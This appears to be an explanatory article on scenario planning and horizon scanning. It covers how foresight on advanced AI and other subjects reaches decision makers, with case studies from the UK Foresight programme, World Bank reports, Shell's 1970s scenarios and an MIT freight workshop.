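# How Foresight on Advanced AI Reaches Decision Makers: Published Reports and Embedded Workshops

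## What are scenario planning and horizon scanning, and when do they count as used?

Foresight is organised work on possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments, companies, armed forces and research groups practise it, and two of their main methods are scenario planning and horizon scanning. In scenario planning, people use several different accounts of the future to examine, compare or revise a decision. In horizon scanning, they search systematically for early signs of change, threats and opportunities.

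A scenario is a consistent, plausible account of one possible future, which need not be the one the writer expects. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies of scenario work, dates this technical sense of the word to the late 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described the different worlds in which a weapons system or military strategy might have to perform.

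Terms vary a little between institutions. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, written for British civil servants, uses "futures" for the whole field and "foresight" for particular tools within it. *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, a working paper by Monteiro and Dal Borgo for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines strategic foresight as the ability to explore possible futures and to act on the results in the present, so scenarios that nobody acts on meet only half of the definition.

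### One question, approached four ways

Suppose a government must decide what its schools and colleges should teach as AI spreads through work.

A forecaster would offer a number, such as the projection cited in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) that global trends, including technological change, will create around 170 million jobs by 2030 and displace about 92 million. Most forecasters carry historical trends forward, then vary key assumptions such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) explains that they assume the overall system will keep working the same way, so their models become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. The projected net gain of 78 million jobs is useful for judging the scale of the problem, but much less so if employers reorganise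 work so thoroughly that today's occupations are no longer the right units to count.

A horizon scanner collects developments that current plans may have missed. One entry might be LinkedIn's estimate, which the World Economic Forum also cites, that demand for AI literacy skills rose by 70% between 2024 and 2025. A single entry supports few conclusions on its own. The Government Office for Science suggests that each scanner write a one-page note every week on what a development is, how it relates to the policy and why it matters, so that ten scanners produce 60 notes in six weeks. Workshop participants then sort the developments by likelihood and impact and pick perhaps four to eight for the report, including some that are unlikely but would have a large impact.

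A scenario planner would ask how well a proposed curriculum would work in several possible futures. In one, AI advances very fast and firms automate before colleges can respond. In another, AI improves gradually and mostly assists people who already know how to use it. Short courses in particular AI tools might be useful in the gradual future but become outdated within months in the fast one.

Any of this work counts as foresight in the full sense, provided that someone connects it to a choice. *Wasted Futures*, an essay from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), gives a small example. Officials at one ministry discussed an extreme scenario for AI in education and realised that exchanges between computer science and the liberal arts would help them prepare for it and would also benefit the workforce today. Futures practitioners call such a choice "no-regrets" or robust,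 meaning that it is useful in most of the scenarios considered and wasteful in none. The essay does not report any action the officials took as a result.

### Two axes, four futures

Most practitioners build scenarios by crossing two uncertainties, an approach that the European Environment Agency associates with the oil company Shell and the consultancy Global Business Network. The preparation matters as much as the crossing. A group first lists the forces that are changing its policy area, under headings such as political, economic, social and technological. It places each force on a grid according to how important it is and how certain its outcome is. Forces that are important and fairly certain call for action now. Those that are important and uncertain, the "critical uncertainties", become the raw material for scenarios, and the Government Office for Science advises starting with at least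 ten of them. Its procedure then runs as follows:

1. Write each critical uncertainty as a line between two opposite outcomes, such as high, steady productivity growth at one end and low, fluctuating growth at the other.
2. Sort the lines into two clusters that are independent of each other, and choose or construct one overarching line from each.
3. Cross the two lines to make four quadrants.
4. Describe life in each quadrant, including work, education, politics and international relations. Every participant contributes to all four.
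5. Give each future a name that doesn't reveal which one the group prefers.
6. Compare the four, discuss what was surprising, and write them up.

Independence is the condition groups can most easily neglect. If the two uncertainties tend to move together, two of the four quadrants describe very unlikely worlds, leaving the group with only two plausible scenarios.

British officials used the method in a project on how society might change by 2050 and what that would mean for greenhouse gas emissions. One axis ran from low to high growth and technological progress, the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The team named the four resulting scenarios Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society, then used them as the starting point for quantitative models and for an exercise with the public.

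The World Economic Forum applied the same technique to AI and jobs:

| | Widespread workforce readiness | Limited workforce readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI advancement** | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| **Incremental AI advancement** | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The work is clear, but it departs from the British advice in several places. The scenario names show which futures are preferred. The horizon is four years, while the Government Office for Science recommends at least five and generally ten to twenty. The axes may not be independent either, since faster AI progress changes what a worker has to know to count as ready.

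Once the four futures exist, a team can test each policy option against all of them to see where it fails, which practitioners call stress-testing. The Forum drew nine "no-regret" strategies for businesses from its scenarios. Some are so general ("align technology and talent strategies") that a company would probably accept them whatever future it expected. Such advice is robust, but it is hard to tell later whether the scenarios changed what a company did.

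Critics have also faulted the two-axis method itself. Postma and Liebl, whose work the European Environment Agency reviewed, argue that people who work from two axes tend to dismiss surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent. People who build scenarios up from a collection of trends have more room for such developments. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt followed a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and found three contradictory interpretations of the same axes. The team never resolved the disagreement and issued several publications that treated the axes differently. So people who produce a scenario diagram together may not share the framework it appears to show.

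### From published reports to embedded workshops

Who sees the four futures, and when, varies widely. Published foresight is work that authors issue as a report or website to readers they do not choose. The Forum's jobs paper is an example because any minister, student or investor can download it. Embedded foresight, at the other end of the range, is work that a team carries out with the people responsible for a decision, on a schedule tied to that decision. The decision owner is the person or body with the authority to decide.

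Several arrangements fall between a published report and an embedded workshop. With a commissioned report, the decision owner picks the question and outsiders write the answer. The British government keeps a list of 35 approved suppliers for such work. In a briefing, authors present finished scenarios to selected officials, who can ask questions but usually can't change the scenarios. In a co-written study, officials help choose the uncertainties and draft the scenarios, but the decision may happen elsewhere or much later.

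A single piece of work can occupy more than one of these positions. The Forum drew on the views of a group of corporate chief strategy officers, so those executives contributed to a document that everyone else received as a finished publication. Published scenarios can also be used in an embedded session. The Government Office for Science describes a one-day exercise in which four to sixteen people responsible for a policy test their options against scenarios they need not have written themselves. Using existing scenarios saves weeks, but they were often written with a specific question in mind, and the Government Office for Science warns that policymakers may need research of their own to get something current and relevant.

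Practitioners tend to favour embedded workshops. The Government Office for Science attributes impact to involving decision makers in the process rather than handing them a final report. That is plausible, because participants have to fill in the uncomfortable quadrant that a reader could skip. But this is advice from experienced practitioners, not a measured effect, and the same officials acknowledge that it is hard to prove afterwards that foresight caused a given impact. In 2009, the European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the large claims that people often make about scenarios.

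### What counts as use

Part of the difficulty is that "impact" covers at least four different things. Officials in the government deciding on its curriculum might read the jobs scenarios. They might change how they think, and stop planning for a single predicted labour market. They might change a decision, moving money from short courses to general education that they would otherwise not have moved. And that change might improve an outcome, so that more displaced workers find good jobs than under the old plan.

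Each claim needs its own evidence. Download figures can support the claim that officials read a report. To show that their thinking changed, a researcher has to know what they believed beforehand. Showing that a decision changed requires some idea of what they would have decided without the scenarios, and showing that the outcome improved requires years of waiting and a comparison with the plan they abandoned. Uptake, meaning the use of foresight in a decision process, doesn't correspond neatly to any one of these claims. Officials who test their plan against four futures and then keep it have still used the scenarios.

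Researchers who study how social science reaches practitioners have divided its use into finer stages. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) analysed a 1998 postal survey covering 1,129 Canadian scholars, using six cumulative stages: the researcher transmits the results, and practitioners read and understand them, cite them, make efforts to adopt them, let them influence a choice, and finally apply them. The main barrier was at the first stage, transmitting the results at all. Citation, which authors often present as evidence of influence, is only the third stage. The answers came from the researchers, who are not ideally placed to know why an official chose something, and the stages end at application, so they don't measure whether anyone benefited.

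A ladder also suggests that a report travels intact to a person who then decides, which Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of how governments use research, thought rarely happened. *Evaluation for Decisions*, her 1987 address to professional evaluators, described policy as the product of many people with competing interests, often with no identifiable moment of choice. People in different offices act on what they already know, taking small steps that close off options until, in her phrase, "a decision accretes".

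The address covers three kinds of use. Direct use, which other scholars call instrumental, occurs when officials change a programme because of a study's findings. Weiss knew of cases, particularly in small programmes where interests did not diverge much, but reported that the results of one study rarely redirect the programme it examined. Conceptual use is slower and more common. Ideas from research spread and change which problems people notice and which remedies they consider, a process known as "enlightenment". In symbolic use, officials commission and cite studies to look like good decision makers, or one side in a dispute uses a study to support its case.

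Some of these labels came from researchers other than Weiss. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, credit Robert Rich with separating instrumental from conceptual use and Karin Knorr with identifying symbolic use. Knorr's version includes an official announcing a study to look active while postponing action. An official could easily use a scenario exercise about 2040 this way.

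These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. Alkin and King repeat an argument from Donald Pelz, roughly as follows. If evidence persuades an official to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If the official had already chosen B and the evidence strengthens that belief, the use is conceptual. If the official then presents the evidence to a legislative committee to defend B, the use is symbolic. An observer who sees only the committee hearing can't tell which use took place, and in *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) the National Research Council doubts that even the users could draw sharp lines. The Council also records Weiss's warning that ideas spread through conceptual use may be oversimplified or wrong, producing "endarkenment", so a scenario may change how a whole ministry thinks without helping it.

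Embedded foresight adds another category, which evaluators call process use. This is the benefit people get from taking part, whatever the findings. Participants may learn how a neighbouring department sees a problem, or notice that they have been relying on an unstated assumption. The Government Office for Science holds that the discussion is often as important as the resulting document. These benefits can be real, but they are hard to distinguish from enjoyment if the organiser measures them by asking participants whether they found the day valuable.

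The OECD uses the term "strategic foresight impact gap", which Monteiro and Dal Borgo define as the distance between foresight expertise and its implementation in pursuit of policy goals. They also describe it as governments' failure to integrate what they learn from foresight with policy action. Both definitions concern action rather than outcomes, so a government could close the gap completely and still get poor results. Neither definition distinguishes scenarios that officials ignored from those they considered and sensibly set aside.

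OECD OPSI notes that foresight publications described a pandemic of animal origin before 2019, and that organisations ignore or forget many such works. The pandemic example is somewhat weaker than it looks, because among thousands of published futures a few are bound to resemble what happened. But there is other evidence that foresight goes unused. The OECD found a considerable impact gap in Finland, even though Finland has one of the most advanced foresight systems in the world. In a later OECD paper, Tõnurist and Orlik report that few governments practise anticipatory governance (foresight combined with experiment and innovation) systematically, and that these efforts are too weakly connected to policymaking.

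## How does a published foresight report come to influence policy?

Somebody usually has to bring a published report to the person who decides, because that person rarely goes looking for it. *The Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* (Da Costa et al., 2008) describes a bottleneck in which foresight projects produce a mass of reports, but policymakers come to them with narrow questions. For example, an official who has to propose a flood budget for the next three years needs the few pages that bear on the budget before the deadline.

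In 2006 the British government's Foresight programme published a project on detecting infectious diseases as 68 separate documents, more than 3,000 pages in all. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), of the London School of Economics (LSE), reviewed that project and seven others in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*. One of their interviewees had received "2 feet of papers" and had no intention of reading them. For some projects, the reviewers could not find a usable summary on the programme's website. They thought the problem often began early, when a team commissioned many scientific reviews without first deciding what question they should answer, so nobody could combine the results. One lead researcher admitted that the fifteen or so reviews the project had paid for played little or no part in its final report.

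Even a short, clear report may find few readers. Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, counted downloads of 1,611 policy reports that the Bank released between fiscal years 2008 and 2012. These were country and sector studies, mostly unrelated to foresight, but few institutions have tracked their reports so carefully after publication. About a third of the Bank's reports (517) had no downloads, almost 40% had between 1 and 100, and only 25 had more than 1,000. Of the 1,201 reports that the researchers could trace in Google Scholar, 88% had no citations.

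The download figures are less bad than they sound, because many of the reports dealt with a technical question or helped the Bank design a loan, and only 49% had informing public debate as a stated aim. A client government could also get a report straight from the team that wrote it, so a report with no downloads may still have done its job if one minister read it carefully. When the Bank surveyed clients about 210 projects, it got answers for 113 on whether the work had led to a change in policy, regulations or institutions, and 77% of those answers were yes. That share is probably too high, because project leaders could choose who received the survey and many recipients never replied.

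According to the outlet Devex, when Bill and Melinda Gates were looking for health causes to support in the early 1990s, the epidemiologist William Foege gave Bill Gates a reading list that included the World Bank's 1993 World Development Report. Devex credits the report with leading Gates to donate $1 billion for vaccination. Gates had already turned towards health and had asked an expert for advice, so it is hard to know how much the report added. But a download count would have included Gates as only one reader, with no record of his donation or Foege's recommendation.

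### Eight British projects, ranked

Dunleavy and colleagues investigated which of the eight Foresight projects had made a difference, and to whom. They interviewed about 50 researchers and users of the research, ran a web survey and read the programme's own one-year reviews. They also counted references to each project across the web, on government sites and on university sites, and searched a press archive. Combining the two kinds of evidence makes sense because people who worked on a project have reasons to remember its successes, and counts of web pages don't depend on memory but can only measure mentions.

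The table gives their ranking, an example of what they found for each project, and the number of press references up to early 2008.

| Ranking | Project | What the reviewers found | Press references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and major impacts in most sectors | Tackling Obesities (2007) | Influence on the national obesity strategy; a new research observatory with about £780,000 a year | 89 |
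| | Future Flooding (2004) | Influence on the national flood strategy and part of the case for a larger flood budget | 70 |
| Major but inconsistent across sectors | Infectious Diseases (2006) | £1.5 million for a handheld device to diagnose animal and plant diseases | 6 |
| | Brain Science and Addiction (2005) | Many mentions on government websites, no specific policy change | 11 |
| Moderate in some sectors | Cognitive Systems (2002) | New calls for research proposals from funding councils | 12 |
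| | Intelligent Infrastructure (2006) | A joint research programme with £1.6 million from the transport department | 3 |
| | Cyber Trust (2004) | Influence on later research programmes | 9 |
| Low or uncertain | Electromagnetic Spectrum (2004) | Possible use by the Ministry of Defence | 13 |

Below the top two, press coverage is a poor guide to influence. Infectious Diseases had only six press references in two years, but officials could name things they had done because of it, and only Future Flooding had more mentions on government websites. The Home Office, the Cabinet Office, the Prime Minister's office and the Treasury all mentioned Brain Science and Addiction online, but the reviewers could not find anything important that any of them did differently. On the research-use ladder that Landry and colleagues applied, officials got no further than citing the work.

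The reviewers' survey and web searches sometimes gave contradictory results. Survey respondents rated the projects' impact on charities and campaign groups at 3.3 out of 7, tied with foreign governments for the lowest score, compared with 5.2 for central government. The web searches put charities and campaign groups near the top. Most respondents were academic scientists, and 57% of them said they weren't sure about charities, so the searches are the better evidence here. The searches had weaknesses too. Government websites mentioned Future Flooding far more often than a National Audit Office report on flood defences, which the reviewers took as a good sign, but Future Flooding had been out three years longer.

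The Foresight programme commissioned the review, and many of the people who praised the projects had gained research grants or access to senior officials through them. But the reviewers reported harsh comments, and their report was at first confidential, which makes flattery less likely. Any bias probably raised the scores of all eight projects, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the general praise. Tackling Obesities has the least certain rank because the project was only seven months old when the reviewers finished.

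### Why flooding and obesity led

Both leading projects finished shortly before the government published a major strategy on the same subject. Tackling Obesities came out in October 2007, and the Department of Health published its obesity strategy in January 2008. Future Flooding came out in April 2004, and the environment department, Defra, published *Making Space for Water*, its strategy for floods and coastal erosion, in March 2005. Serious floods in 2000 had alarmed ministers, and Defra was already consulting on a response when the Foresight team began work in late 2002.

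Officials therefore had a strategy to write, and the team gave them figures for it. The team estimated that annual flood losses could reach £27 billion by the 2080s in the worst of four scenarios if policy stayed the same, and that a mix of physical defences and softer measures, such as financial incentives, could hold average annual damage to about £2 billion. One senior official told the reviewers that the work had helped quantify how much the government needed to spend. Defra also adopted the idea of a mixed "portfolio" of measures in its strategy. Specialists had held this idea before the project, but one official thought the project had brought it into the mainstream of government.

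The same floods prompted both the strategy and the interest in a Foresight project, so the project's influence can't simply be credited to good timing. Defra would have written a flood strategy in any case. One official said that without Foresight the department would have done a less comprehensive job and "would have eventually got round to it". Another put the project's weight in the strategy at 30 to 40%. That figure is only a guess, but it is more useful than most claims of impact because it leaves room for other causes.

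Someone also has to notice when a report is well timed. The Intelligent Infrastructure project, on the future of transport, finished some months before the Stern report on the economics of climate change, but nobody made a specific link between them. However, a report can gain readers well after publication. Doemeland and Trevino found that one World Bank report was downloaded 544 times in its third year, more than in its first two years combined.

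In both leading projects, the people who did the foresight also helped with the strategies, which makes it hard to tell how much influence came from publication. Lead researchers from the obesity project chaired or guided advisory panels that oversaw the writing of the government's strategy. Flood researchers took part in Defra's consultations, and Defra officials took part in the Foresight workshops. The flood team also held three policy workshops, briefed the civil servants who head departments, and met Treasury officials two or three times. David King, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, championed the work.

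Future Flooding was therefore published foresight for a student who downloaded the summary, but much closer to embedded foresight for Defra. The disease-testing device in the table also came from something closer to embedded foresight. A government scientist who worked on plant diseases said the idea came from spending time with specialists in animal and human health, which didn't require any of the 3,000 published pages.

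But official involvement alone can't explain the ranking. Senior civil servants often sat on the oversight groups of Foresight projects, including projects that had little effect, and the programme generally identified departments that might take over the work. The more influential projects also had a department whose existing job matched the subject. Defra and the Environment Agency could take over the work on flooding, and the Department of Health could take over the work on obesity. Interviewees said that no department clearly owned the follow-up to the Electromagnetic Spectrum project. A scenario such as AI 2027, which was published without a government client, starts without a department to take it over.

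Some interviewees thought that Defra had at first tolerated even the flood project, the best case, rather than supported it, because officials did not want outsiders analysing their policies. The team took care not to make recommendations, and one interviewee thought it was probably good that Defra believed it was coming up with the ideas itself. Letting officials think the ideas are theirs may be a good tactic, but it makes the report's influence much harder to trace, because they won't credit the report.

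It is also unclear how much the scenarios mattered. The flood team used its four scenarios as inputs to a model of damage and cost, and people admired the work mostly for its numbers. The obesity team also wrote scenarios, but its large map of the causes of obesity drew the most comment. One consultant told Dunleavy and colleagues that reading other people's scenarios was "notoriously boring". Another futures expert could not name any government policy that had come from an explicit futures technique. The two successes are better evidence for the influence of well-timed scientific reviews with cost estimates than for the influence of reading scenarios.

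### Advisers, campaigners and the press

A report can also influence a decision through people who have no authority to make it. After the floods of 2007, the government asked Sir Michael Pitt for an independent review, and his interim report referred to the Foresight work eight times. Ministers who had never read Future Flooding could learn of its findings from Pitt's report, three years after Future Flooding was published.

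Campaigners, by contrast, use reports to support demands they already have. Small organisations can't afford to model flood damage to the 2080s, so a government study gives them evidence they could not have produced. Several told the LSE reviewers that Foresight projects gave them "hooks" for their own messages. Campaigners take the findings that help their case to officials or companies that have not read the report. The National Flood Forum, a charity, used the flood study in its work with the Association of British Insurers on lower premiums for householders who protect their homes. This changed practice without a government decision. The risk is that officials and companies get a selective account of the report, since campaigners have little reason to pass on findings that weaken their case.

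This route was much less reliable where local councils had to act. Many councils put the flood report on their websites but seem to have done little else with it. Some interviewees saw almost no effect at local level, which they blamed on a lack of money and expertise. Local newspapers, however, covered the flood and obesity projects more often than national ones did.

The press picked up Tackling Obesities when, according to interviewees, public interest in the subject was at a peak, so it is hard to tell whether such coverage has an effect of its own. In a sample of World Bank reports, the 17 that the Bank released early to journalists averaged 208 downloads, against 109 for the rest. Doemeland and Trevino found that the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for each report's cost, so the Bank may have been publicising its more expensive work.

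The pattern for citations was different. The publicised reports averaged 7 citations and the others 0.9, and cost did not explain the gap. However, one of the 17 publicised reports had 51 citations, perhaps because its author wrote about the subject in the *New York Times*, and it alone accounts for 3 of the 7 in the average. Another report had two citations until the Bank reissued it as a working paper with a new title, which was then cited more than 50 times. Researchers may have ignored the original simply because it was not in the kind of series they read.

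### How much of the flood money came from the report?

The LSE review's strongest claim is that Future Flooding raised public spending, and this is the only case where the reviewers found a specific effect on the Treasury. But the review gives three different versions of the claim. In the summary, civil servants say the project "partially influenced" the Treasury's decision to increase funding for flood risk management to £800 million a year over three years. In the list of the project's impacts, it "led to" a rise from £500 million to £800 million a year. In the detailed case study, the increase was an extra £200 million, agreed in 2005, which took the total to £800 million over three years.

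These amounts can't all be right, because £800 million a year is three times as much as £800 million over three years, and the starting points also differ. Anyone who quotes the list of impacts makes a much bolder claim than someone who quotes the case study, although both cite the same review.

"Partially influenced" fits the interviews best. Nobody the reviewers interviewed in government or academia credited Foresight alone with the money, though most accepted that it had played an integral part. This influence is plausible, because an official explained that the Treasury won't consider a request for more money without research behind it, and the flood team supplied cost estimates from outside the department that wanted the money. Defra presumably wanted a larger budget already, so part of this was symbolic use in Pelz's terms, though it may still have been decisive.

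One academic gave a less tidy account of how the figures reached the Treasury. In this account, the team and the Treasury had an unspoken agreement that the team would present its results in a deliberately confusing way, to avoid alarming the Treasury about the cost. If that is true, the programme's best-known success didn't come from following the usual advice to state the message clearly.

### A claim the reviewers could not confirm

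Researchers on the Intelligent Infrastructure project were also confident that they had influenced the Department for Transport. One told Dunleavy and colleagues that the department had worked the Foresight scenarios into its strategic business planning. Members of the team said that they had developed a fifth scenario after publishing the original four, and that the department had adopted it as its own vision of the future. The reviewers could not find anyone at the department to substantiate the claim about business planning.

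The claim could still be true, since officials change jobs often and the person who used the scenarios may have left. The department also funded related research, and its chief scientific adviser, who had been a researcher on another Foresight project, was using scenario work there. But the other evidence is weak. Only seven central government bodies mentioned the project on their websites, and only the transport department did so more than once. Local authorities manage much of the transport system, but the reviewers found no mention of the project on any of their websites, and a senior council official called the report "a bit of a five minute wonder".

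If the reviewers had interviewed only the project team, they could have listed the transport department's business plan as an impact. Many claims of influence rest on this kind of testimony, from authors who gave a presentation, got a warm response and later heard that somebody was using the work. A named official, a dated document and a description of what the department would otherwise have done would make such a claim much stronger. For most of the eight projects, the reviewers could get only some of this evidence.

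### Foreseeing a change and causing a response

Another kind of evidence is whether the issues horizon scanners picked turned out to matter. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) revisited their first global conservation scan, which in 2009 had chosen 15 little-known issues that might have large effects on biodiversity. They followed each issue through the scientific literature and the news, and judged that five had become widely prominent and had widespread effects, among them microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

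Eleven out of 15 is a respectable score for a list that avoided well-known problems. It would mean more with a comparison, such as a list of issues the scanners considered and rejected in 2009. The scanners also assessed their own list, and deciding what counts as "moderate" takes a lot of judgment. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* restates the result a little more firmly, saying that five of the issues "have become major global issues".

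A scan can be right about every issue and change no decision, so its accuracy is not direct evidence of uptake. Microplastics, for example, would have spread through the oceans whether or not anyone had put them on a list. The organisers also claim influence. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, the fifth in the annual series, includes among its main points "This exercise has been influential in the past." In *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), on The Applied Ecologist's Blog, the organisers repeated a remark that this could be the most effective funding ever to come from Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, and added that many participants would agree.

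Participants are poor judges of whether the scan influenced their work. A conservation charity that now works on microplastics may have learned about them from the scan, from the scientific papers the scanners were reading, or from the television news. To tell which, someone would have had to ask the charity in 2009, before the list came out, what it planned to work on, and ask again afterwards.

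## What happens in a workshop built into a real decision, and does it change judgments?

Shell made scenario planning famous among companies, and the best-known account of how it worked there comes from one of its planners, Pierre Wack, an economist who directed the oil company's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, described two failures before describing a success, which makes his account more believable than most accounts people write of their own influence.

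In 1971 his team gave Shell's top managers four scenarios for the oil market. One carried existing trends forward. In the others, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take, the world economy grew at half the expected rate, or coal and nuclear power took market share from oil. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but the managers did nothing with them.

Wack attributed this to the scenarios, which listed things that could happen but gave managers no way to judge between them. He didn't think the managers feared uncertainty, because they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling where there might be no oil. For those decisions, though, they had geological theory and comparisons with similar rock. Wack had already met the same problem with scenarios at Shell's French company, where he used the two-axis method to cross the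 supply of natural gas with the government's control of the oil market, and got four futures with simplistic, conflicting strategies.

The planners then studied the oil-exporting countries. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Iran's reserves would start to fall within about five years, so it would gain by pumping less and charging more. No large exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so none had much reason to keep expanding production as fast as buyers wanted.

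In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios to top management. In the first, oil supply ran short around 1975 and prices rose sharply. The second showed managers who expected steady growth what would have to happen for business to continue as usual. The planners called one scenario in the second family "three miracles". Oil companies would have to make very large finds in every region at once, producing countries would have to sell as much as consumers wanted, and there could be no wars or accidents, because there would be no spare capacity to cover them.

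Shell's top management liked the scenarios enough to extend scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The next tier of managers attended unusually long meetings and seemed appreciative, and the planners thought they had persuaded many of them. Over the following months, the planners found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, although feedback forms collected at the end of those meetings would have indicated success.

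Wack concluded that managers decide from a mental model of their business, and that scenarios that don't change that model are like "water on a stone". So in 1973 Shell's planners started from what managers already believed and worried about. The economy was booming, and many executives wanted to keep building refineries and tankers. The planners made the oil disruption their main expectation, then added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or fifteen years late. A new oil facility takes about five years to bring into service and about fifteen to pay off, so managers could work out how much Shell would regret holding back if the planners were wrong. The planners also told each group what the disruption meant for its own work. They told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that theirs was about to become a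 low-growth industry.

Wack reported that the redesigned scenarios worked. But the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and he wrote that it convinced any managers who still had doubts. The scenarios therefore had only a few months to take effect on their own, and Wack gave no figure for that period to compare with the earlier "third".

### How the story grew

Shell (2013) recalled in its anniversary book that when the crisis came, its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Some of them were, but Wack's own article does not support the claim for all of them.

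Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team, often disagreed with Wack. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that oil reached only $6.15 a barrel in "Energy Crisis", the highest scenario in the January 1973 scenario book. He had privately told Shell's chairman that he guessed $10 to $12, and remembers the actual rise as consistent with that. His memory of his own forecast may be unreliable after fifty years, but the $6.15 figure comes from a document. The planners correctly expected prices to rise, but they underestimated the increase and expected the disruption about two years later than it came.

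Jefferson also traces a specific purchase to the scenarios. The early work on coal and nuclear power led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a gas-cooled reactor, in 1973. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, recalled that the team's work had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. This is one of the clearest links between a Shell scenario and a Shell decision. The purchase was an expensive mistake, because Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981.

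According to Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, the heroic version of the Shell story came later. The business journalist Art Kleiner wrote the main account of Wack as a corporate heretic, then ghostwrote books for two other former Shell planners. Insiders also organised and paid for the only public collection of Shell's scenario records, so Fosbrook doubts that anyone can establish exactly what happened. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, draws on that collection to argue that Shell meant the scenarios to persuade governments and the public as well as its own managers. If so, some of the surviving documents were written partly as advocacy.

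Another historian, Turnbull (2022), thinks the sceptics go a little too far. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* draws on Wack's papers and British government files, and concludes that the scenarios did influence the company. But it also reports that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages, and that Wack and a colleague set out to frustrate Shell's senior executives for four or five days at a retreat in a French monastery, until tensions reached breaking point and the executives became easier to persuade.

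Another difficulty is that an organisation can copy the scenarios and the meetings but may not have anyone as skilled as Wack to run them. Harvard Business Review (2013) reports that Davidson brought Wack in to get the attention of the most senior executives, and Jefferson calls his presentation skills formidable.

Wack's account of his failure is probably better evidence than his account of his success, because he had an incentive to report that managers acted on the 1972 scenarios, yet he reported that most did not. His explanation for why the 1973 version did better is reasonable, but the embargo makes it impossible to check. Whether Shell then outperformed its rivals is a separate question from whether the scenarios changed managers' judgments.

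### A day at a freight workshop

Wack's article contains no record of what each manager thought before seeing the scenarios. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected such records in three workshops for American transport agencies, as part of a project called Future Freight Flows. The team asked participants the same questions before and after they used scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). The first workshop was at Washington State's transport department, the second at an ocean port and the third at the federal transport department.

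Each agency chose investments it was considering, such as highways, rail lines and ports, and invited experts to advise it on them. The experts included owners of haulage firms, transport executives from large companies, government planners and academics. The agency kept the authority to decide.

The researchers wrote the four scenarios beforehand, which took a good deal of work. In Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, they describe a symposium for a few dozen managers, twelve short draft scenarios, a round of comments and a survey of people who worked with freight. Each workshop used three or four of the finished scenarios, depending on how many experts came. In the first two workshops the procedure went as follows:

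1. A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in an online questionnaire, the pretest. For every investment it asked whether the agency should go ahead, given the region's needs over the next 30 years, and how confident the expert was.
2. The researchers assigned each expert to one scenario at random, while making sure that every scenario got a similar mix of shippers, hauliers, planners and others. The expert received a 12-page brochure about that scenario.
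3. On the day, the head of the agency told participants that it would consider their evaluations in its planning. The experts then split up by scenario, picked out its main features and watched a five-minute news broadcast from 2 November 2037.
4. Each group discussed what the region would need from its transport system in that world.
5. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. The experts placed poker chips on a shared sheet, explained their votes and could then change them.
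6. The experts filled in the questionnaire again. This first posttest measured their views after one scenario.
7. After lunch everyone watched all the videos. Representatives of each group presented its votes and reasons, and the whole room discussed which investments held up across the scenarios.
8. Within a week, the experts filled in the questionnaire a third time. This second posttest measured their views after several scenarios.

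An expert might have to spend the morning working through a scenario that threatened a favourite project, then hear in the afternoon why people in another group had vetoed that project or given it most of their points.

### Sorting three investments

At step 7, participants separated the robust investments from the contingent ones, which are useful in some scenarios and wasteful in others.

An invented example shows how the votes produce these labels. Suppose the government from the curriculum example has three proposals, and ten people evaluate them in each of the World Economic Forum's four scenarios for AI and jobs. The proposals are general education for adults (writing, mathematics and statistics), short courses in today's AI tools, and a new college that trains people for routine office work. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person casts one veto. Each cell gives a proposal's share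 of the points, then its share of the vetoes.

| Scenario | General education | AI tool courses | Office-work college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress (fast AI, ready workforce) | 75% / 0% (useful) | 15% / 50% (wasteful) | 10% / 50% (wasteful) |
| The Age of Displacement (fast AI, unready workforce) | 80% / 0% (useful) | 10% / 40% (wasteful) | 10% / 60% (wasteful) |
| Co-Pilot Economy (gradual AI, ready workforce) | 45% / 0% (useful) | 50% / 10% (useful) | 5% / 90% (wasteful) |
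| Stalled Progress (gradual AI, unready workforce) | 30% / 10% (neither) | 55% / 10% (useful) | 15% / 80% (wasteful) |
| **Overall** | **Robust** | **Contingent** | **Wasteful** |

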